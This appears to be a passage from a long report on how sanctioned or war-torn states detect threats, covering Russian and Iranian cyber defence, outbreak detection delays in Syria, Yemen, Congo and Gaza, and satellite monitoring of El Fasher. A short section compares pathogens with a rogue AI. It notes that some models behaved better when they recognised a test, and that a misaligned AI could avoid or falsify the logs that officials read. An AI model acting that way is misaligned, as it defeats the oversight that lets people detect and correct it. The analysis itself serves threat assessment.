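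The economist Johannes Wachs tracked emigration from Russia using the locations that programmers list on their public GitHub profiles. By November 2022, 11.1% of the active developers who had listed Russia before the invasion listed another country, while the equivalent share in similar countries nearby was 2.8%. The difference of about 8 percentage points is close to the minister's 10%, and because Wachs did not rely on official data, the agreement makes both figures more credible. Another 13.2% had hidden their location, so the true share who left may be higher. Those who left were more active and better connected to other programmers than those who stayed.

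None of these figures is a count of security specialists. A programmer in Yerevan may still be reading a Moscow bank's logs, so the Russian case differs from that of Lebanese officials whose departure left their posts vacant. Nobody is likely to work on classified networks from abroad, so distance matters more there. Shadayev counted people outside the country at one date, so his total left out those who had left in the spring and returned by December. Wachs's method would record a return only if the programmer updated their profile. It is therefore hard to say how many have come back since.

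### Iran: attacks on fuel and banks

Iran had trouble buying Western software long before 2022, and many of its organisations ran pirated copies. Pirated programs may not get the maker's updates, and whoever copied them may have added malicious code. The best-known cyberattack on Iran is Stuxnet, malware that damaged centrifuges at the Natanz nuclear site. *Securing U.S. Critical Infrastructure* (2025) compares Iran's systems with the outdated, unpatched ones that attackers exploited in Ukraine's power grid.

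Comparing Ukraine with Iran weakens the case against sanctions. In 2015 Siemens released a patch for the protective relays that attackers targeted in Ukraine the following year. Many Ukrainian operators had not installed it, although no sanctions prevented them. Stuxnet used several flaws that nobody had yet patched, so Iranian computers with every available update would still have been vulnerable. Iranian staff noticed only that computers kept restarting. A small Belarusian anti-virus company that was able to deal with Iran identified the malware in 2010, after a customer there complained.

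Later attacks hit services that ordinary Iranians use. In October 2021 hackers disabled the system that let drivers buy subsidised petrol with state-issued cards, and stopped sales at stations across the country. A group calling itself Predatory Sparrow claimed that attack and another in December 2023, which disrupted about 70% of Iran's petrol stations. Many analysts link the group to Israel, which has not confirmed a connection. During the 12-day war with Israel in June 2025, the group claimed to have destroyed data at the state-owned Bank Sepah. The next day it took about $90 million from Nobitex, Iran's largest cryptocurrency exchange, and sent the money to addresses from which nobody could recover it.

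State bodies run the fuel network, and Bank Sepah is on the American sanctions list, so both fall outside the exemption that lets Iranians have anti-virus software. This fits the idea that sanctions left Iran's most important systems less protected, but Predatory Sparrow is evidently a capable attacker with political aims, and it might have succeeded even against a bank whose software was all properly licensed. The second fuel attack is stronger evidence of weak defences. Two years after the first, the same attacker disrupted the same kind of system, which suggests that the operator had not learned enough from the first investigation, whether because it lacked foreign specialists, money or competence.

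Iran's government responded to the 2025 attacks by cutting most of the country off from the global internet, which it said was necessary to stop further attacks. It imposed another nationwide blackout in January 2026, during mass protests. A shutdown hinders intruders who need a connection from abroad, but it also prevents Iranian engineers from downloading patches or asking foreign colleagues about a strange file. The state therefore isolated its own defenders more than any sanctions had, when they most needed outside help.

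Iran has also lost engineers, although data on how many are poor. Pooya Azadi and colleagues at Stanford University estimated in 2020 that about 3.1 million Iranian-born people lived abroad, up from half a million before the 1979 revolution. That total covers all occupations and four decades of politics, war and economic hardship, so it does not measure how many security specialists left because of sanctions.

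### What isolation did not take away

Both states still have capable people. Rapid7 (2022) recorded Russian state hackers and pro-Russian groups still attacking targets in Ukraine and Italy three months after the invasion. But a country can be good at attacking and bad at defending, because an attacker needs to find only one flaw, usually in somebody else's software, while a defender has to keep thousands of ordinary computers up to date. The country's best programmers may also prefer working for the intelligence service to working for a provincial hospital.

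Kaspersky provides the strongest evidence that isolated defenders can still recognise new threats. In 2023, more than a year after its suspension from FIRST, the company noticed unusual traffic from iPhones on its office network. Its analysts found spyware that had entered through flaws unknown to Apple, with traces going back to 2019. They reported the flaws to Apple, which fixed them for users everywhere. Every step in the detection chain worked, including the report from a Russian firm to an American one, despite very poor relations between the two countries.

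Kaspersky is unusual in having collected malware from customers around the world for decades, but the American ban of 2024 stopped it from seeing threats on computers in the United States. Domestic products have the advantage that a foreign supplier cannot switch them off. However, fewer outsiders look for faults in a program used in only one country, and anyone who finds a flaw in it may be able to break into many of that country's offices at once.

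### Measured and asserted effects

The legal restrictions and the suspensions are well documented, and the scale of Russia's IT emigration in 2022 is reasonably well measured. The evidence for their effect on security is mostly opinion. Nobody has published how long Russian or Iranian organisations took to install urgent updates before and after they lost their suppliers, or how long intruders stayed in their networks undetected. Comparing those times with those of similar organisations in a country without sanctions, such as Kazakhstan, would help separate the effect of sanctions from that of poor maintenance.

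Without such figures, it is reasonable to infer that sanctions slow the defence against known attacks and delay foreign warnings, since both effects follow directly from what the companies and associations withdrew. There is little evidence that sanctions left either state unable to detect unfamiliar threats, and the iPhone case shows that at least one Russian company still could. The claim that isolation made these countries safer is no better supported. Russian officials can list the foreign products they have replaced, but that doesn't show whether the replacements detect as many threats.

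## Disease outbreaks in war zones: how long new threats went unseen

Disease surveillance offers the best-measured record of weak states facing threats they did not expect, because epidemiologists publish how long outbreaks went unrecognised. They work out when the first patient fell ill and compare that date with the day officials recognised the outbreak. Security agencies seldom publish how long intruders went unnoticed, which is one reason the effect of sanctions on Russian and Iranian computer defences remains a matter of opinion.

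### From a sick patient to a declaration

An outbreak usually becomes official in six stages. A clinician suspects that an illness is unusual and reports it to a district health officer. Somebody takes a sample, a driver or pilot carries it to a laboratory, and technicians test it. If the result is positive, the health ministry declares an outbreak, which tends to bring money, staff and foreign help.

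Wars close laboratories, so aid agencies set up early-warning systems that rely on symptoms. Selected clinics count patients with about a dozen conditions and send the totals to a central office, which investigates when a count passes a threshold. Busy health workers need simple definitions of these conditions. In Yemen, they recorded a suspected cholera case whenever a patient had three or more liquid stools in 24 hours, according to *Cholera epidemic in Yemen, 2016–18*.

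*Adoption and use of the 7-1-7 metrics*, a study of Cambodia, explains that the 7-1-7 target gives health workers seven days to detect an outbreak after it emerges, one day to notify the responsible authority, and another seven days to complete seven early response actions, including a first investigation. For a disease that is normally absent, the first seven days begin when the first known patient develops symptoms. For one that is always present, they begin when cases rise a set amount above their usual level, according to *Evaluation of response to a cholera outbreak in January 2024*.

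Countries with working governments often miss the 7-1-7 target too. *Implementation of the 7-1-7 target for detection, notification, and response* reviewed 41 public health events from 2018 to 2022 with health officials in Brazil, Ethiopia, Liberia, Nigeria and Uganda. The countries met the seven-day detection limit in 54% of events, the one-day notification limit in 71% and the seven-day response limit in 49%. The slowest detection took 157 days. *Implementation of 7-1-7 for improving timeliness in outbreak detection and response* found that Thailand met the same limits in 85%, 73% and 83% of 1,435 events in 2024 and 2025, and met all three in half of the events.

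Thailand's three shares multiply to 51.5%, very close to that half. This is roughly what would happen if the stages failed independently, an assumption made and then questioned in the earlier invented example. The assumption seems to suit a country at peace, but it is much less likely to suit a district where the same fighting closes the clinic, the road and the laboratory.

Published averages may also be too favourable. *Adoption and use of the 7-1-7 timeliness metrics* reports that Liberian officials left four outbreaks out of their 7-1-7 records, mainly because missing reagents had badly delayed laboratory confirmation.

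### Syria: polio and two warning systems

In September 2012, during Syria's civil war, the World Health Organization (WHO) and the Syrian health ministry set up an early-warning system called EWARS, which covered only government-held areas. Polio reappeared in mid-2013. *The impact of conflict on infectious disease* links its return to the collapse of health care and the flight of medical staff. WHO confirmed the outbreak at the end of October, after the virus had circulated for about three months.

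The outbreak prompted a second system, EWARN, for areas outside government control, according to *Measles in conflict-affected northern Syria*. The Assistance Coordination Unit, an aid body in Turkey linked to the Syrian opposition, ran it with support from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). *The role of public health information in assistance to populations* reports that by the end of 2014, 321 of EWARN's 335 clinics were reporting from nine of Syria's 14 governorates, and the system had generated 3,502 alerts. Other data collection in opposition areas was haphazard. Aid groups used incompatible forms, and a shared database was of limited use inside Syria because it had no Arabic translation.

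The health ministry's routine reporting failed badly in Idlib from 2015 to 2018 and in Raqqa from 2014 to 2017, according to *Cutaneous leishmaniasis in Syria*. Having a second surveillance system helped Syria more than duplicate institutions helped Yemen's banks, because it covered territory that the ministry's system could not reach.

Until late 2024, EWARS served 13 million people in Syria and EWARN another seven to eight million. It is hard to say which was better at catching outbreaks. They never covered the same area, so more alerts from one could mean more disease, more clinics or more vigilant staff. *Responding to health needs of women, children and adolescents within Syria* credits the two together with detecting several outbreaks, including polio. But *The early warning and response systems in Syria* describes limited communication between them. An outbreak that crossed the front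 line could therefore look like two small ones.

### Yemen: cholera reports that kept arriving

Yemen's health authorities and WHO launched an electronic warning system in 2013 and expanded it from 98 reporting sites to 1,982 by the end of 2016. Cholera broke out that year, and the central bank split in two. Every day during the epidemic, an officer in each of the 333 districts compiled a list of patients and sent it to the governorate. An emergency centre combined the lists, and WHO staff removed duplicates.

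Alerts came in faster than health workers could check them. *Assessment of electronic disease early warning system for improved disease surveillance* found that only 21% were verified within 24 hours in 2016. The study calls the warning system resilient, and reports did keep coming through years of war. Its praise for the completeness of the data needs more caution, because the software makes clinics fill in every field, and complete forms give no information about villages without a clinic.

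Published outbreak data are also incomplete. *Signatures of Cholera Outbreak during the Yemeni Civil War, 2016–2019* found that data were missing for nine of 172 weeks, and excluded the governorate of Hadramaut and the island of Socotra because of inconsistent reporting. In Somalia's warning system, the share of clinic reports that arrived on time rose from 24.6% to 96.8% between 2017 and 2020, but completeness peaked at 57.7%, according to *Evaluation of the electronic Early Warning and Response Network (EWARN) system*.

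Yemen recognised its cholera epidemic early but was still reporting cases in 2019. Polio was harder to recognise because other illnesses also paralyse children and only laboratory tests can tell them apart. When polio spread in Yemen in 2021 and 2022, slow laboratory confirmation delayed the first response and insecurity limited it, according to *Circulating vaccine derived polio virus type 2 outbreak and response in Yemen*.

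### Eastern Congo: Ebola and attacks on responders

On 1 August 2018 the Democratic Republic of the Congo declared an Ebola outbreak in its eastern province of North Kivu, eight days after another had ended elsewhere in the country. According to *The impact of conflict on infectious disease*, conflict in North Kivu delayed detection of the outbreak there by about three months.

Violence continued to hamper the response after the declaration. From January 2019 responders recorded more than 350 incidents that disrupted their work, 80% of them directed at their staff or buildings, according to *The cost of insecurity*. On 19 April Richard Mouzoko was shot dead while chairing a meeting of health workers at a hospital in the city of Butembo. *Public health round-up* (2019), a news column in WHO's journal, reported that responders there suspended vaccination and surveillance for several days in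 early May.

At the end of November 2019, attackers killed four more responders. In the following week, health workers reported and investigated fewer alerts than the November average, according to *Public health round up*. The drop meant that fewer people were looking for cases, but anyone who saw only the totals could have mistaken it for good news.

Residents also had political reasons not to report illness. North Kivu had long supported the opposition, and in December 2018 the government cited Ebola when it excluded several areas from voting in the national election. *New Mixed Methods Approach for Monitoring Community Perceptions of Ebola* says this deepened mistrust. A family that believed the outbreak was a political trick had little reason to report a sick relative. The outbreak lasted more than 21 months and infected 3,461 people, including probable cases, according to *Recommendations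 for the COVID-19 Response at the National Level*.

### Gaza: polio in the sewage

In June 2024, nine months into the war in Gaza, six sewage samples from Khan Younis and Deir al Balah contained poliovirus. The strain descended from the weakened virus in oral vaccine, which can regain the ability to paralyse where too few children are immune. The Global Polio Eradication Initiative announced the result on 16 July, before anyone had reported a case of polio, according to *Public health round-up*. *Navigating the poliovirus threat* (Saleh, Musleh and colleagues, 2025) reports that in August a laboratory confirmed polio in a paralysed ten-month-old.

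*Surveillance to Track Progress Toward Polio Eradication* notes that fewer than 1% of polio infections cause paralysis. By the time one child is paralysed, the virus has probably infected more than a hundred people, many of whom shed it into the sewers. Sewage testing can therefore detect polio without a parent reaching a clinic or a doctor suspecting the disease, the stages of detection that war damages most.

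Tests detected poliovirus before the first known case of paralysis, but possibly long after the virus reached Gaza. Genetic changes suggested that the strain may have arrived as early as September 2023, nine months before the samples were collected. The response was then fairly quick because the warring parties paused fighting for a vaccination campaign and a suitable vaccine already existed. Health workers had vaccinated 552,451 children by 13 September, according to *Public health round-up*. A second round reached about 94% of the target group, though only 88% in the north. These tests detect poliovirus, so they would not have revealed a disease nobody was looking for.

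### Ituri in 2026: the wrong test

Congo's latest Ebola outbreak comes closest to a novel threat. It began in Ituri, a north-eastern province with several armed groups, and the cause was Bundibugyo virus, a rare relative of the Zaire species behind most Ebola outbreaks. The chronology below draws on Akem and Oben's *Operational epidemiology of the early phase of the 2026 Bundibugyo virus disease* (2026); *The 2026 Bundibugyo virus disease outbreak*; Kresge, Kinzelmann and Kew's *Ebola outbreak likely started months ago, spread undetected in Africa*; and ABC News' *WHO says Congo's Ebola outbreak started months before it was declared* (2026).

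| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| February | Probable start, according to WHO's later reading of the virus's genes |
| 20 April | First confirmed death |
| 24 April | A health worker, the earliest patient with a documented onset, falls ill |
| 5 May | WHO learns of unexplained deaths in the mining area of Mongbwalu, where four health workers died within four days |
| 8 May | Officials issue a formal alert |
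| 14 May | A laboratory in the capital, Kinshasa, identifies the virus |
| 15 May | Congo declares an outbreak |

Clinicians mistook some early Ebola cases for malaria or typhoid. When they suspected Ebola, the provincial laboratory in Bunia tested 20 samples with a cartridge that detects only the Zaire species, and all were negative. Akande, Bright and colleagues argue in *Known pathogen, unprepared system* (2026) that these results may have made doctors less suspicious of Ebola and led them back to diagnosing malaria. The samples then travelled about 3,000 kilometres to Kinshasa, where technicians had a broader test and sequenced the virus within 16 hours. Conflict and bad roads can slow such shipments, according to WKYU's *This Ebola outbreak raises questions about when it all began* (2026).

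Scientists had known about Bundibugyo virus since 2007, so it was a new threat in Bunia but not in Kinshasa. Even after people knew that Ebola was in the region, clinicians could mistake it for other diseases. *Case of Bundibugyo Virus Disease in Goma, Democratic Republic of the Congo* describes a woman who had brought a body from Bunia for burial. She was treated for malaria and then dysentery before she reached a hospital that tested her for the virus.

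The warning of 5 May took 11 days if counted from 24 April, four more than the 7-1-7 target allows, and more than two months if counted from February. The measured delay depends on how many early cases investigators find, so a country that investigates badly will seem to have detected the outbreak faster than it did.

The outbreak then grew far larger than the one in 2018. By 29 November WHO had counted 12,366 confirmed cases and 6,082 deaths, according to Infokava's *Ebola in Congo kills more than 6,000*. Late detection only partly explains the difference, since responders in 2018 had a vaccine against the Zaire species, but no vaccine was licensed against Bundibugyo.

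Detection in Congo's Ebola outbreak stayed poor long after the virus was identified. When responders trace contacts well, most new patients are people they are already monitoring. In August, 60% to 70% of new cases were not on contact lists, and in November the head of Africa's public health agency put the share above 80%, according to The Rio Times' *Congo Ebola Outbreak Passes 11,500 Cases* (2026). WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) reports that 452 of the 720 deaths in the three weeks to 17 November happened outside treatment centres.

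Violence and unpaid wages both hampered the response to the Bundibugyo Ebola outbreak. Cullinan (2026) reported in *Six Months Into Ebola Bundibugyo Outbreak, Conflict Is Biggest Obstacle To Response* that three patients and 1,000 contacts fled after rebels attacked the town of Cantine-Aloya in early November. The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières complained that the large sums raised were not reaching frontline staff. Some health workers went on strike over missing pay, a problem Lebanon's ministries have also faced.

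Congo's testing capacity grew from two laboratories to more than two dozen, and responders halted rapid transmission in most of the early centres, including Mongbwalu, according to a joint statement by aid agencies about their own work in allAfrica's *Six Months On, Accessing Hard-to-Reach Communities Key to Halting Ebola Outbreak* (2026). The agencies also said that 400 to 500 new cases a week were still appearing elsewhere. Yeni Şafak's *Democratic Republic of Congo's confirmed Ebola cases top 12,000* reported that later that month, fighting near Mongbwalu trapped health workers in a maternity ward for over 24 hours, and WHO moved its team out.

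Uganda received infected travellers from Congo but contained its outbreak at 20 cases. Its laboratories had the advantage of learning within days which virus to look for. In 2025, Congo ended a 64-case outbreak in Kasai, outside the eastern war zone, within three months, according to allAfrica's *Uganda*.

### Sudan and the aid cuts

Cholera spread widely in Sudan during 2024 and 2025 and reached displaced people in Darfur, where telephone service had mostly failed and no civilian administration was functioning. Case counts from such places are best read as minimums, because they include only patients who reached a clinic that could still send a report.

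The United States closed its aid agency, USAID, in 2025. Akande and colleagues report that health aid worldwide fell 21% in one year, driven by a 67% drop in American contributions. *The cost of blind spots* argues that the closure weakened outbreak detection, using the 2026 Ebola outbreak as its main example.

The American funding cuts may well have removed people who would have noticed the deaths in Mongbwalu sooner or moved the samples faster. But the test cartridge used in Bunia would have missed Bundibugyo virus regardless of funding, and the CDC still had about 25 staff in Congo. The 2018 outbreak went undetected for about three months even though American funding was plentiful then. A convincing test of whether the cuts slowed detection would compare detection times in districts that lost American funding and districts that kept it.

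### Where detection failed and what repaired it

The table sets the probable start of five outbreaks against the date on which somebody recognised them.

| Outbreak | Probable start | Recognition | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syria, polio | Mid-2013 | October 2013 | About 3 months |
| West Africa, Ebola | December 2013 | March 2014 | About 3 months |
| Eastern Congo, Ebola | About May 2018 | August 2018 | About 3 months |
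| Gaza, polio | September 2023 at the earliest | June–July 2024 | Up to 10 months |
| Ituri, Ebola | February 2026 | May 2026 | About 3 months |

The West African Ebola outbreak began in Guinea, which was at peace, and went unrecognized for three months. This suggests that remoteness, poverty and symptoms that look like malaria can hide a new disease even in peacetime. The five outbreaks cannot show whether war delays detection, because all of them grew large enough to become famous, and outbreaks caught early rarely do. War's clearest effect came after an outbreak was recognized, when attacks stopped investigations and patients' contacts scattered.

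The most common early failure was that nobody nearby could identify the illness. Clinicians usually saw the patients, and reports often reached people elsewhere. In Ituri, laboratories outside the war zone identified the illness, though having the right test nearby is quicker.

Simple case definitions also helped because they do not depend on knowing the cause. According to *Ebola Virus Disease Outbreak*, a suspected Ebola case during the 2018 outbreak was a fever plus three listed symptoms, and the list included any sudden, unexplained death. That definition would fit the Bundibugyo Ebola virus as well as the Zaire one. It would also fit many malaria patients, so it works only if staff have time to sort through the false alarms.

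Local staff did most of the monitoring. Syria's second system relied on clinics already treating patients in opposition areas, and by November 2026 Congo had trained more than 17,000 community health workers. Outside agencies could pay and equip these workers, but residents would not report a death to them without trusting them first.

### How far the comparison with a rogue AI holds

No rogue AI is known to have spread through a weak state, so the comparison with disease outbreaks rests on how the two threats work. A warning about either would pass through the same detection chain, whether a nurse or a network engineer noticed the threat first.

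Both threats can also be mistaken for familiar problems. Ebola looked like malaria, and an AI system that stole money or passwords would probably look like a criminal gang. A scan for known malware might find nothing if the system had logged in with a stolen but valid password, and investigators might then stop looking, as they nearly did in Bunia after 20 samples tested negative. Suspicion persisted in Ituri because malaria could not easily explain a cluster of illness there. For an AI, the equivalent might be several unrelated offices losing control of their accounts in one week, but someone would have to receive all their reports to notice the pattern.

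The comparison between pathogens and misaligned AI fails mainly because a pathogen does not deceive its observers. It cannot learn which clinics report cases, and it behaves the same way whether or not anyone is testing for it. Some AI models, by contrast, have behaved better when they showed signs of recognising a test. Sewage sampling works because infected people cannot choose to stop shedding virus, but a misaligned AI that knew which logs officials read might avoid leaving traces in them.

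Laboratories can also sequence a virus that nobody has seen before and use its mutations to estimate when it arrived. Investigators have no comparable way to work out an AI system's goals from the traces it leaves, and an intruder can delete or falsify logs. Sick people also look for help, while companies often hide break-ins.

An AI may be easier to stop than a virus in one respect, because a company that hosts a model can cut off the model's access within minutes if it notices the problem. The three-month delays are therefore a poor guide to whether delays with AI would be shorter or longer. The order of events in Mongbwalu is more useful. WHO heard about the deaths nine days before a laboratory identified the cause, so officials who waited for a diagnosis before isolating patients would have lost those days. Officials facing an unexplained cluster of computer failures would also have to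 decide whether to act before knowing the cause, and they would have no equivalent laboratory to identify it.

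## What outsiders can see in a collapsed state

Foreign laboratories could identify the Ebola virus in Ituri only after somebody sent them blood samples, but satellites can photograph a place that sends nothing out. The best-documented case is El Fasher, the capital of North Darfur in Sudan, which the RSF besieged for about 18 months and captured on 26 October 2025. Researchers at Yale University's Humanitarian Research Lab warned governments about the city for more than two years and published evidence of mass killing the day after it fell, but the killing continued.

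### Warnings before the fall

The lab compares commercial satellite images with heat data, news reports, social media posts and accounts from people on the ground. It began work on Sudan in May 2023 for the Conflict Observatory, a US State Department programme that gathered evidence of war crimes. The lab's director, Raymond (2026), told a British parliamentary committee in *Written Testimony* that by July 2023 the direction of the RSF's arson attacks suggested that the force meant to encircle El Fasher, and that up to 1.5 million people had taken refuge in the city and nearby camps.

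A later study of the surrounding farmland combined several sources. NASA satellites that detect heat recorded fires around El Fasher between 31 March and 12 June 2024. Because farmers also burn fields, the researchers compared the fires with those of the previous five years and found an increase of more than 330%. High-resolution images showed which villages had burned, and a measure of plant growth showed where people had not returned. The researchers identified 41 burned farming villages that had supplied the city with food, and 68% of them showed no sign of human activity months later. Cultivated land within two kilometres of the villages had shrunk by 82%, according to allAfrica's *RSF Razed North Darfur Farming Communities to Induce Famine*.

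As the siege tightened, the lab published a report about every nine days. In August 2025 it mapped more than 31 kilometres of earth walls that the RSF had built around the city. allAfrica's *No Safety or Escape for Civilians in North Darfur* (2025) reported that the lab confirmed more than 50 shelling incidents in one camp between 30 August and 10 September, and counted 190 new graves in one cemetery in under six weeks. On 26 September, a month before the city fell, the lab told British diplomats at the UN that RSF vehicles were in position to cross the last minefield.

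### What the images showed afterwards

The lab's analysts look for objects that are about the size of a person, were absent from earlier images and lie near newly discoloured ground. They describe these objects only as "consistent with" human bodies because, even in the sharpest commercial images, at about 30 centimetres to a pixel, an adult lying down is about six pixels long. The table lists what they reported.

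| Published | Main findings |
|---|---|
| 27 October 2025 | Probable bodies and reddish ground in images taken the same day |
| 31 October | At least 31 clusters of probable bodies |
| 6 November | At least 34 clusters, and two patches of disturbed earth consistent with mass graves |
| December | At least 150 clusters seen by 28 November, of which 108 had changed in size and 57 had disappeared |
| October 2026 | Eight of nine markets empty, and burning sites at five hospitals |

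The lab interpreted the shrinking clusters as evidence of a campaign to hide the dead, according to Middle East Eye's *Sudan's RSF conducting campaign to cover up mass atrocities in el-Fasher*. One cemetery gained about 90 burial mounds in the weeks before the takeover and none in the month after, Dabanga's *Yale lab ‘confirms RSF mass killings and cover-up in El Fasher’* reported. With so many deaths in the city, the lack of new graves suggests that families could no longer bury their relatives, which indirectly supports the lab's interpretation.

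The anniversary report's evidence from vegetation is weaker. Plant growth across the city in early 2026 was 9% above its pre-war average, which the lab attributes to the disappearance of people, animals and traffic, but different rainfall could also have caused an increase of that size. The variation within the city is more convincing, because growth rose 13% in the deserted south-east and under 3% in the neighbourhood where most of the remaining people live, according to allAfrica's *Yale Report Reveals El Fasher's Devastation a Year After RSF Takeover* (2026).

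### Confirmation and correction

UN humanitarian staff first reached El Fasher two months after it fell. In February 2026 the UN human rights office reported more than 6,000 killings in the first three days of the offensive. OPB's *At least 6,000 killed over 3 days during RSF attack* (2026) reports that the office interviewed 140 victims and witnesses, whose accounts agreed with the satellite images and videos. The UN's fact-finding mission for Sudan, which interviewed 320 people about the siege and takeover, concluded that the killings bore the hallmarks of genocide. These interviews are the best confirmation of the lab's work, because the witnesses did not depend on its images.

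The death toll is much less certain. Raymond estimates that as many as 60,000 people may have been murdered in October and November 2025, ten times the number the UN documented for a three-day period. The UN expects the true total to be well above its own figure, but the images cannot show how far above. The lab said that the size of a mass grave does not show how many bodies are in it, because people often bury them in layers. Its estimate therefore also relies on reports from the ground, UN figures and Sudanese journalists. According to Westminster Brief's *Sudan Humanitarian Situation*, an MP told the House of Commons that 60,000 people had been killed, omitting the "may".

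The lab probably also underestimated how many people had escaped. On 31 October it said that much of the population might be "dead, captured, or in hiding", according to Arab News' *New satellite images suggest mass killings persist in Sudan’s El-Fasher*. Two days later the International Organisation for Migration said more than 70,000 people had been displaced from the city since the takeover.

### Locating the videos

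RSF fighters filmed many of the killings themselves. Investigators can find where a video was filmed by matching its buildings and roads to satellite images, and work out the time from the angle of the shadows. The Centre for Information Resilience's *Displacement, Detentions, and Killings Following the RSF Takeover of El Fasher* (2025), published 11 days after the city fell, uses these methods to date the first videos from inside the army's base to between six and seven in the morning. It also matches footage of at least 100 detained men to a satellite image from the same day, and identifies several commanders.

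One widely shared video supposedly showed RSF fighters killing people in the city's Saudi Hospital. The investigators traced it to a university building. The killing on film was real, but a channel that supported the army had posted the video, so the false location may have been a mistake or propaganda. The correction did not disprove a separate World Health Organization report that more than 460 people had died at the hospital. The investigators found no footage from inside the hospital that they could verify.

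Video also misses whatever nobody films or posts. Women hardly appear in the detention footage, and the investigators treat their absence as a warning sign of sexual violence but not as proof. Some of the dead near the city's outer wall wore uniforms, so the RSF may have attacked retreating soldiers there as well as civilians. In one video, a fighter forces prisoners at gunpoint to call themselves militants before he shoots them. Confirming where and when the video was filmed would not show that their confession was false.

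### What governments did with the warnings

The lab briefed British officials more than two dozen times. In June 2024 Britain led the UN Security Council to adopt a resolution demanding that the RSF end the siege. Raymond says the RSF's vehicles then stopped moving, and tens of thousands of people fled during the pause. One of the lab's confidential sources said the United Arab Emirates had told the RSF to pause its attack. Raymond says the RSF resumed the attack once it and its backers saw that nobody would enforce the resolution.

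If he is right, outside pressure worked briefly. But the claim about the Emirates, which deny arming the RSF, depends on one unnamed source. The day after the vote, the Sudanese army also announced the death of a senior RSF commander in El Fasher, and that death could have disrupted the attack without any order from abroad.

Raymond told the committee that ministers had put Britain's relationship with the Emirates ahead of the people of El Fasher. Kate Ferguson, who runs a British charity that works to prevent atrocities, partly blamed the Foreign Office's culture. She cited Britain's aid watchdog, which found that officials considering ways to protect civilians in 2024 had chosen the "least ambitious option". The development minister, Jenny Chapman, said she could not remember ministers ever choosing less than the most ambitious option on Sudan. She also doubted that publicly blaming the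 Emirates would have had much effect, and feared it would lose Britain influence there, according to the House of Commons International Development Committee's *UK response to atrocity and conflict prevention* (2026). Without the internal documents, outsiders cannot tell whose account is closer to the truth.

The witnesses also disagreed with officials about how to warn. Raymond said the Foreign Office told the lab in 2024 to wait until it was sure and then say once that the city was falling. The lab had judged an assault imminent in November 2023, almost two years before the city fell, and officials who hear "imminent" for that long may stop listening. Ferguson replied that repeated warnings are part of prevention, because each delay lets some people escape. Her argument is stronger for a siege, which builds up over months, than for a sudden attack.

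After El Fasher fell, Britain issued statements and directed £23 million in previously announced aid to North Darfur, according to the Commons debate *Sudan: Protection of Civilians*. It later imposed sanctions on senior RSF figures. The UN Human Rights Council ordered an inquiry. "Our wake-up calls were not heeded," the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, told the council, according to ADF Magazine's *Videos Reveal Brutality Unleashed by RSF in El Fasher* (2025).

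El Fasher shows the limits of outside help with the detection chain. Foreign analysts observed the burned villages and earth walls, recognised what they meant and reported them to people with power, but could not authorise a response. In July 2023 the lab had suggested that the Security Council send a UN brigade from South Sudan before the dry season made the roads passable, though Raymond admitted at the time that this was unlikely. The Council had the authority but did not send troops, and Sudan's army could not hold the city. Officials acted on a quarter of the warnings that reached them in the earlier invented example, but on almost none of those about El Fasher.

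### Other outside watchers

Satellite analysts and video investigators mostly look for physical violence. Three other groups watch computers and networks from abroad.

Outage monitors track the messages networks use to announce their addresses to the rest of the internet, send test signals to see which addresses answer, and measure traffic. They recorded Sudan's blackout in February 2024 as it began. But these methods can give different results. When Iran cut off most of its users in June 2025, traffic fell sharply but the country's networks kept announcing their addresses, so anyone who watched only the announcements would have missed most of the shutdown.

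Security researchers sometimes find hacked devices without entering the country. In 2018 the American security company Lookout and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, exposed a spying operation that had stolen messages and photographs from thousands of people in more than 20 countries. The hackers had left a server full of stolen data open to the internet. Phones apparently used for testing had connected to wireless networks at a Beirut building of General Security, a Lebanese intelligence agency. Its head denied that the agency had such capabilities. Because of the phone evidence, a discreet warning to the Lebanese state might have reached the people responsible. The DigiNotar case presented the same difficulty.

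A foreign response team can see far more once it is inside. After hackers wiped Albanian government computers in July 2022, Albania brought in the FBI and Microsoft. The investigators read the damaged systems' logs, blamed Iran, and found that the intruders had first gained access about 14 months earlier, which no outage monitor could have detected. But the team arrived after the damage, and a second attack hit Albania's border-police systems that September.

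Albania had one government that could invite outside investigators, but in Yemen, a team invited by the government in Aden could not enter a server room in Sana'a, which the Houthis control. UN investigators also lacked access after El Fasher fell. Neither Sudan's government nor the RSF answered their requests, so they interviewed survivors in Chad and South Sudan.

| Watcher | What it sees | What it misses | Whose permission it needs |
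|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite analysts | Fires, walls, vehicles, graves | Events indoors, under cloud or between images | The companies that sell the images, and sometimes their governments |
| Video investigators | Place, time and often faces | Whatever nobody films or posts | None, if the footage stays online |
| Outage monitors | When a network disconnects | The cause, and often small areas | Usually none |
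| Security researchers | Exposed or infected machines they can reach | Closed networks and careful intruders | Usually none to find a machine, but the owner's to clean it |
| Foreign response teams | Logs and files inside the network | Whatever intruders erased | The host state and the system's owner |

### Money, images and attention

In January 2024 the Yale lab stopped taking State Department money for its Sudan work so that it could issue warnings independently, and private donors funded it instead. This probably allowed the lab to keep publishing its El Fasher reports. In early 2025 the Trump administration cut off the lab's funding for Ukraine, where it had traced children deported to Russia. Researchers lost access to their database and satellite images, according to KRDO, a Colorado broadcaster. A State Department spokesperson said the decision reflected an assessment of American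 interests. *Yale Humanitarian Research Lab resumes work after federal funding halt* (Yale Daily News, 2025) reported that the department then granted a six-week extension to preserve the evidence. *With only 2 weeks of funding left* (Fratsyvir, 2025) reported that by June the lab had handed over its data and had two weeks of money left for the Ukraine project.

Private donors also attach conditions to their money. Matthew Smith, who runs the human rights group Fortify Rights, told the British committee that two charities had withdrawn funding because his group criticised China's record.

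Analysts also depend on the few companies that sell sharp images. In March 2025 Maxar, the American company now called Vantor, confirmed that Washington had suspended Ukraine's access to images through a US government programme. A company or its government could also cut off a university lab. Analysts sometimes withhold details too. In November 2026 the Yale lab confirmed that Sudan's army had bombarded the town of El Nahud but withheld the exact locations to protect civilians, according to allAfrica's *Yale Lab Confirms Saf Strafing En Nahud, West Kordofan* (2026). Outsiders therefore could not check the finding.

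Governments and donors also pay more attention to some wars than to others. Within days of Russia's full-scale invasion, 43 states referred the situation in Ukraine to the International Criminal Court. Smith said that no member state had done the same for Myanmar, despite years of evidence. Chapman told the committee that Sudan receives little notice until something like El Fasher happens. So the number of reports about a country is a poor measure of how much is going wrong there.

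### What these methods could see of computing

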